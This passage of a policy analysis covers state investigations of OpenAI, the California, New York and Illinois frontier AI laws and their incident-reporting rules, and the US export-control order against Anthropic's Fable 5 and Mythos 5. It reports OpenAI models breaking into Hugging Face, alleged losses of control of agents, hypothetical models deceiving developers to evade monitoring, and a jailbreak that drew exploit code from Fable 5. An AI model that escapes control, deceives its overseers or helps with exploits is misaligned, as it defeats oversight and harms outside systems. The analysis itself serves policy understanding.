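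The fifteen attorneys general had asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and The Next Web interprets the two documents together as a way to find witnesses and protect them. That is plausible, but the request also makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics. Some employees may be less willing to put concerns in writing if they expect a state investigator to read them.

Alabama's legal theory is weak relative to its long list of requests. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether OpenAI broke consumer-protection law by failing to keep its products safe. But the victim of the breach was another AI company, an unreleased model was partly responsible, and none of the sixteen requests mentions a consumer in Alabama. OpenAI could reasonably argue for narrowing the subpoena.

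California avoided this difficulty by suing for public nuisance as well as under its unfair-competition law. A public-nuisance claim concerns harm to the public and doesn't depend on anyone having bought anything. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitored, secure testing were misleading, and that its tests endanger anyone with a computer on the internet. California also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a number outsiders would have had little chance of learning without a subpoena.

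### What a broad subpoena costs

Alabama's subpoena is public, so it shows in some detail what a company has to do.

OpenAI must first preserve every record that may be relevant, which in practice means switching off automatic deletion for the people and systems involved. For a model developer, these records include technical logs as well as email. The fifteen attorneys general quoted a Reuters report that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the amount of data OpenAI's evaluations produce.

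The subpoena covers six named OpenAI entities and their employees, officers and board members. OpenAI must find and hand over earlier versions of each document along with the current one, and a draft with a different note in the margin counts as a separate document. If a document no longer exists, the company must explain who destroyed it, when and why.

Lawyers must read much of this before OpenAI hands it over, mainly to find privileged material, such as legal advice. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires an entry for every document they withhold or black out, giving the date, author, recipients, a description and the reason. Privilege is harder to judge after a security breach, because engineers and lawyers work on the same incident and copy each other on their messages. An engineer's timeline of the breach might be an ordinary business record or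 part of the lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit, and the state can challenge OpenAI's classification either way.

OpenAI also has to deliver pages as numbered image files, with no more than 1,000 in a folder, supply a key to its abbreviations, and hand over anything relevant it finds later. Someone has to swear in a notarised statement that the company concealed nothing. The deadline was 14 September, 25 days after Alabama issued the subpoena.

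The subpoena describes the work required but doesn't say what it would cost. If a search turned up 500,000 documents and a reviewer got through 50 an hour, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year, and would cost $1 million at $100 an hour. These numbers are invented, and an AI company is better placed than most to use software for the first sort. X's estimate of millions of pounds for answering Ofcom's data demand suggests roughly the same scale, although Ofcom wanted statistics more than emails. A few million dollars is small relative to OpenAI's revenue.

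Engineers' and executives' time is probably scarcer. Temporary staff can do the reviewing, but only the engineers who ran a test can explain what went wrong in it, and several authorities want to ask them. Executives can't delegate everything either. Altman discussed children's safety with California's attorney general in September 2025, and the Florida Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable. A personal defendant needs his own lawyers and will very likely have to testify.

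OpenAI seems to have given California much less than the states demanded. According to the California complaint, it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is only California's account, and in August OpenAI had promised to give authorities a technical report once it finished its own review. If California's account is right, OpenAI kept its response costs down but was sued.

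### What the coalition saves

A company facing 42 attorneys general would much rather answer one subpoena than 42, because it can argue about scope once, with New York, and produce one set of documents. Smaller states also gain, since many couldn't staff an investigation of a frontier developer alone. On this view, the June subpoena reduces overhead even though it is very broad.

Joint action gave OpenAI fewer opening demands than it might have had, but it has not prevented separate lawsuits, because a coalition can't make its members wait for the result of a joint investigation. If the June coalition has the same members as the December letter, at least six of them have sued OpenAI on their own: Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia. Alabama would be a seventh that acted alone. Six of the August group's fifteen members were among the states that sued in October, and Florida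 had already sued.

The other complaint about coalitions is that OpenAI can't tell what would satisfy them. If a statute requires a report within 72 hours, a company can check whether it sent one in time. The ban on deceptive practices gives no such test for sycophancy. A model that never agreed with anyone would be useless, and no state has said how much agreement would violate the ban.

The second reading is more persuasive, because most of the overhead comes from not knowing when the matter will end. But the states have become clearer about what they want as they moved toward court. According to EPIC, Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent, a way to opt out and limits on how much it collects. OpenAI could build all of these, but Florida also wants it to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, which is much harder to turn into an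 engineering task.

A settlement could supply the missing detail, since its terms would work like a short statute that applied only to OpenAI. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers and social media, and Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the October suits against OpenAI. OpenAI would gain most from a settlement that nearly every state joined. If it settled with New York's coalition but not with Florida, California and the October group, it would have to meet one set of terms while still arguing with the other states over theirs.

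### Product changes and their causes

OpenAI made ChatGPT safer for children while authorities were asking questions. The day after the June subpoena, the company said it had already built age prediction and parental tools, barred advertising aimed at children, and added safeguards that direct people in difficulty to real-world help, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The subpoena can't have caused these measures because they were already in place.

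Pressure before the investigation might have influenced OpenAI's conduct. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety on 25 August 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). At about the same time, parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide. In September, the FTC sent its orders, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote jointly to OpenAI. By 23 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the parents' lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

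All of this happened within about a month, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects. The lawsuit probably deserves some of the credit, because it linked the problem to a named person and a set of chat records. Bonta also had unusual leverage. His office was looking into OpenAI's plan to restructure itself, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, so the company had a strong reason unrelated to consumer-protection law to keep him happy.

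The changes OpenAI made after July 2026 are no easier to attribute to a particular cause. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework after the Hugging Face breach and asked California to toughen a safety law, The Next Web reported in August. By then OpenAI had heard from fifteen attorneys general and the European Commission, but the breach was also a very public failure that any competent safety team would have wanted to fix. The June subpoena is an unlikely cause, since New York served it a month before the breach.

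## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The attorneys general suing OpenAI rely on laws that give developers few specific requirements to check their compliance against. California, New York and Illinois have also passed statutes specifically for frontier developers, which set out the documents they must publish and the deadlines they must meet. California's statute has been in force since January 2026. New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

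The three laws are alike because New York and Illinois largely copied California. New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, S.B. 315, on 6 July 2026.

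### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million the year before, it is a "large" frontier developer and has the fullest duties.

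Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty provisions in all three laws mention only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could ignore these duties without risking those penalties, although it might still be sued under consumer-protection law.

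Under all three laws, a developer can have duties before its model is on the market. A large developer's framework must cover models that it uses only internally, and the developer must send each state a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, normally every three months. The states have therefore avoided most of the EU's dispute over whether its law covers internal research. However, they define a reportable incident so narrowly that developers would not have to report many failures during internal tests.

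### What one safety framework can cover

The table compares the state laws with the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
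| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue threshold |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Same | Same | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Report on a new model | Published, with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
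| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No provision | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | Non-retaliation listed as one sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Outside checks | Optional, but the developer must disclose their extent | Same | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators, or a justification for having none |
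| Registration | None | At least every two years | At least yearly | Notification of each model under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The framework is the easiest part of compliance to share across the three states. Their laws list the same ten topics for it to address, in nearly the same words, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so a framework that satisfies New York's law should also satisfy those of California and Illinois.

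The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code requires more than the state laws do. A framework must divide risks into tiers, justify which ones are acceptable and assign responsibility for them within the company. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. A developer could write one framework for the EU and, with small changes, publish most of it for the states. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why.

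Developers can also use the same evaluations for the report on each new model. All three states let developers include this report in a system card or model card, which many already publish when they release a model.

Other duties need separate work:

- **Registration.** New York and Illinois want the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only those with 50% or more. Large developers also split the cost of running each state's programme.
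- **Reports on internal use.** The quarterly summaries go to three state agencies, though the same text should do for all of them.
- **The EU model report.** The AI Office gets it without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- **Whistleblower channels.** California and Illinois require large developers to update an anonymous complainant every month and, as a rule, to show complaints to directors every quarter. One channel can serve both states.
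- **Incident reports and the Illinois audit.**

Registration and the quarterly summaries are mostly clerical. The fees will probably be small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If a state spent a hypothetical $4 million a year on its programme and ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $400,000. The EU report and the Illinois audit require more attention from people who understand the models.

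### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the law's transparency section, which includes following its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. For example, if a developer's framework requires it to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but wouldn't have to repeat it. This is narrower than a requirement for third-party model evaluation, which is how CSIS treats it.

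The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can ban copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Suitable auditors may be hard to find. They need technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, which could exclude firms that hold shares in a developer. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing, where standards are far more settled than in AI safety. The late start should help because it gives the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build expertise, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois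 Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, but the results could matter in all three. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates each state's law, so California's attorney general could read the published Illinois report and begin an inquiry. One lapse could then lead to three penalties, each up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum total of $3 million would be 0.03% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales.

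### A breach in which nobody is hurt

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer finds out the same day, and nobody is in danger. The deadlines in the table suggest that the developer would have to report the theft within 3 days of discovery in New York and Illinois, 5 days under the EU Code and 15 days in California.

In fact, only the EU report would normally be due. The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents", and they define these almost identically:

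1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
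4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The theft fits none of these, even if the stolen model was worth billions. A catastrophic risk has to come from the model's own conduct or its help with a weapon, and the laws don't count lost share value as property damage. If the thieves used the model to hurt someone months later, the theft could become reportable only then.

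The omission looks deliberate, at least in California. The whistleblower chapter of the same act defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that results only in property damage, but the California Legislature didn't use that wording for incident reports.

The EU Code explicitly lists cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights as examples of serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must report these breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers that haven't signed the Code have no fixed deadline.

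The same definitions limit what OpenAI would have had to report to California about its models breaking into Hugging Face. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, the breach was reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that it was running a hacking test, because the exception covers evaluations meant to elicit deception of the developer, and a hacking test isn't necessarily one.

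If a breach involves such deception, the deadlines in the table apply, but they run from different events. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, starting from that point or from a determination that an incident occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The statute joins the two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which prevails, so a careful company would use the earlier one. Under the EU Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

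For example, engineers might see suspicious logs on day 0, have good reason to believe on day 2 that a model has evaded its monitoring, and confirm it on day 6. Reports would be due on day 5 in New York and Illinois. California's could be due as late as day 21 if discovery means confirmation. The EU deadline would probably be day 7, since a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough to start the reporting period.

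### An imminent threat to life

In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

But this rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four definitions require that harm has already happened. If a developer loses control of a model that then interferes with a hospital's equipment, patients may be in immediate danger even if none has been hurt yet. Speed matters most in this situation, but read literally, the laws don't require a report until the first injury, unless the model also deceived its developer. Any sensible developer would call the hospital and the police at once anyway. A court might well read the laws more broadly, because a rule about imminent danger makes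 little sense if it usually applies only after someone is hurt.

The EU Code has no 24-hour rule. Its shortest reporting deadline is two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If someone dies, the company has ten days.

| What happened | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights; nobody is hurt | Usually no report | Usually no report | Usually no report | Day 5 |
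| A model deceives its developer and causes a serious breach, materially raising catastrophic risk | Day 15 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| A runaway model endangers patients; nobody is hurt yet | Unclear; at most day 1 | Unclear; at most day 1 | Unclear; at most day 1 | Day 5 for a serious breach; day 2 for critical infrastructure |
| A runaway model has injured someone, and others are in imminent danger | Day 1 to an emergency authority, day 15 to the state | Day 1, then day 3 | Day 1, then day 3 | As above; day 15 for serious harm to health alone |

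The table assumes that every deadline runs from day 0. It also assumes that the 24-hour warning is required in addition to the ordinary report, which is the cautious reading.

A developer can write the state reports quickly. They must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short, plain description. The first EU report also covers the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's planned response. The company then has to update the European Commission's AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The different deadlines complicate the first week, but most of the work is in the EU follow-up reports, which a company would have to write even without the state laws.

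### What the public can see

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, because it has to be on the company's website. But California exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with summaries of internal risks and reports from whistleblowers. The state's Office of Emergency Services has to produce anonymised annual reports on incidents, starting in 2027. New York's first report is due from 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. Until California's first report comes out, outsiders can't tell from the public record whether developers are having few incidents or reporting them in private.

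Even then, the numbers may be small because the definition is narrow. OpenAI allegedly told California about more than 80 losses of control during testing, but it would not have had to report most of them if they injured nobody.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a state may prefer to sue under broader laws than S.B. 53. Under those laws, the state can seek court orders about how the company runs its tests, whereas S.B. 53 provides for fines. The most useful part of S.B. 53 for enforcement is the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises legally binding. But a developer can weaken a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

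States can also learn about problems from developers' employees. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific danger from catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. California adds stronger remedies, including attorney's fees for a successful plaintiff. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

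### Accepting another regulator's rules

All three states can accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of their own. California and New York can do so only for incident reporting. The federal rules must be at least roughly as strict as the state's, and New York still requires copies of the reports.

Illinois goes further by treating a developer that follows an approved federal rule as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The rule must also require independent audits equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state agency must designate such rules if they exist. Agencies in California and New York may choose whether to do so.

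Guidance from a federal agency can qualify, so this doesn't require Congress to act. The federal government could remove some duplicated duties fairly quickly by publishing good incident-reporting standards. But it would have to adopt the kind of rules that the White House considers burdensome when states write them.

None of the three laws gives developers credit for following EU rules. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that comply with the EU's rules as compliant with its own. The request had some merit, because an EU report on a theft of weights would contain more information than California's law requires. But granting it in full would have deprived Californians of some information. The Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only when this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, while S.B. 53 makes them publish the framework itself. The Code also has no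 equivalent of the 24-hour rule. California could have accepted a copy of the EU incident report and kept its other requirements, which would have spared developers some writing with little loss to the public.

### Federal pressure and Colorado's retreat

The White House would rather displace the state laws than coordinate with them. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it, according to CSIS. In the December 2025 executive order that created the litigation task force, the White House also threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. This included broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

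An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The second argument is difficult while Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. By its own terms, S.B. 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

The threats didn't stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the order, and Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York weakened its bill by moving to California's existing standard, but this was probably not meant to satisfy the White House, which opposed such laws altogether.

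Colorado has narrowed its 2024 AI law, which xAI challenged in court. The law dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its narrowing is weak evidence that federal pressure would undo the frontier laws. Colorado had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the executive order. The law also applied to many employers and lenders that merely use AI, so it had far more potential opponents within the state than a law covering only a few very large developers. The frontier laws also require much that developers were already doing.

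A federal statute like the one the administration recommended in March 2026 would be a more serious threat to state laws than the task force, because it would displace future laws as well as existing ones. Supporters of the state laws also want Congress to act, but they want it to copy those laws. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. CSIS finds that the core of the state laws is already inspiring a possible federal bill.

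### How much of a patchwork there is

The law firm Skadden calls the Illinois act part of an "emerging patchwork", whereas another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as a third state using "the same core regulatory template" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois largely overlap. They use the same thresholds, cover the same ten framework topics and define incidents in nearly the same words. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding rules on frontier AI. A company that complies with California's law already meets most of New York's requirements, but it must also register in New York and meet a shorter deadline for reporting a rare kind of incident. Illinois adds an audit requirement, but the audit would cost the same if Illinois were the only state with a law.

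The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions of frontier models and developers. If California moved its threshold to 10^27 operations and New York didn't, the laws would no longer cover the same models. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own frontier bills, and Michigan's includes outside audits.

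Companies that object to fifty different sets of AI rules may have a point about laws on other subjects, but S.B. 53, RAISE and S.B. 315 are too similar to be their main examples. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, and rules on chatbots, hiring or deepfakes have much less in common than these three statutes do.

A federal law that displaced only the three state frontier laws would reduce developers' burden less than one might expect from the number of statutes. If it kept the template the three laws share, developers would still write the framework, the model reports and the incident reports, but would send them to one agency. They would avoid two registrations, two sets of quarterly mailings and some legal checking. A federal law without audits would reduce the burden more, because the audit requirement goes furthest beyond what the other states demand.

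## The federal order that withdrew Anthropic's models

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all its customers, including Americans, and most of them waited 19 days to regain access to either one. None of the three state laws provides for such a ban, though the White House opposes state AI laws as too burdensome.

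### Mythos and the executive order

Anthropic itself first restricted access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. In April it offered the model only to a small group of partners, to keep attackers from using it, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. The company was also on bad terms with the government. The Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

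On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three steps:

1. The government tests how well a model can hack, using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
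2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer, though reports often describe the period as a 30-day review before release. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

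The order adds that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for new AI models.

### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic could not have followed the new voluntary process, which didn't exist yet, but it did have older testing arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

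The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off both models, while its other models stayed available.

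On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including whether other models had the same abilities, who could decide to restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company subject to a published rule could look up the answers to most of these questions.

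The models returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Bove puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on when other Mythos partners, including those abroad, would get access.

### How an export control can stop a domestic product

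American export controls can apply even to technology that never leaves the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an engineer from India who works there, the law treats this as an export, known as a "deemed export".

Under this rule, a chatbot user's nationality matters more than the user's location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded a French student in Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and every wrong guess could have been a violation, so cutting off everyone was the only safe way to comply immediately. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

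The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms this account and gives the legal basis. Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence. He relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

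The department had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

Mayer Brown identifies two more ways in which the order was new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of the model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export as long as the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. Those advisory opinions were still on its website in June. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that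 the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute. The court may never decide that question, because the government can argue that the case became moot when the controls ended. The next developer to get such a letter would then still not know whether the statute allows it.

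### The government's security case

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the order. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who bypassed them completely would have Mythos 5. The government had just learned of a way past some of the safeguards, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Officials could not be sure that nobody would find a way past more of them, and a foreign intelligence service that found one would not report it. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives the concern a factual basis.

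A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" over the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the directive was less of a surprise than Anthropic's statement implies.

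Anthropic replied that the technique revealed no unusual ability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. If the result is right, an export control could not have kept this ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it.

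The government's best answer is that it was worried about what else people might extract from Fable 5, not about one piece of code. That would justify a short pause while experts checked. It is harder to see why the department sent no technical explanation with the order, or why foreign users were the problem when an American criminal could have used the same trick.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had evaluated the risks itself (S&P Global, 2026). He said the evaluation was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department. The centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong, though it may have reached that view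 only after the order. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

### The terms of return

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When he lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

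Anthropic describes its side of the arrangement in more detail. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
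- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, as people call methods of getting around safeguards, and share its fixes;
- provide staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing and joint research;
- work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could find the method. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. There was no agreed scale on 12 June, so Anthropic and the government were arguing about whether a jailbreak was serious without a shared definition of "serious".

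Much of what Anthropic promised was not new. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it says its promises combine existing work with new proposals. Only the new proposals can count as effects of the directive. The expanded early access could become the most important of these, because Anthropic has now made a commitment to the Commerce Department that it would be unwise to break.

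### What the interruption cost

Neither Anthropic nor its customers have published a figure for their losses. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus lists the June restrictions as a business risk that could recur and warns of "significant reputational harm". The prospectus also says that the company may suffer material revenue losses, but the article links that warning to February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

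Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, to $17 billion, and that the company made an operating loss. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the first day of that quarter, so nearly all the sales lost to the directive fell in the second quarter. The directive could therefore have contributed to the slowdown only indirectly, for example if customers had become wary of depending on Anthropic.

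At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's entire revenue over 19 days would be about $3.5 billion, which is a rough upper limit on lost sales. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because customers could keep using all the older models and few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

Investors worried instead that the government could issue another such order. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the end of the controls raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. The difference is one outside model's estimate of risk and shouldn't be counted as money lost.

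The order also caused problems for people outside Anthropic. Although it was a cybersecurity measure, organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair holes in their own systems lost the model for at least two weeks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses that build on such models to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Anthropic's users also face a small continuing inconvenience, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

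### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Anthropic partly regained Mythos 5. It had planned to open the model to everyone but began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had done it at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House offices for science and technology and for cybersecurity took part in the talks, PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported.

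RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by the company. The public release therefore came at least 12 days later than OpenAI said it had planned.

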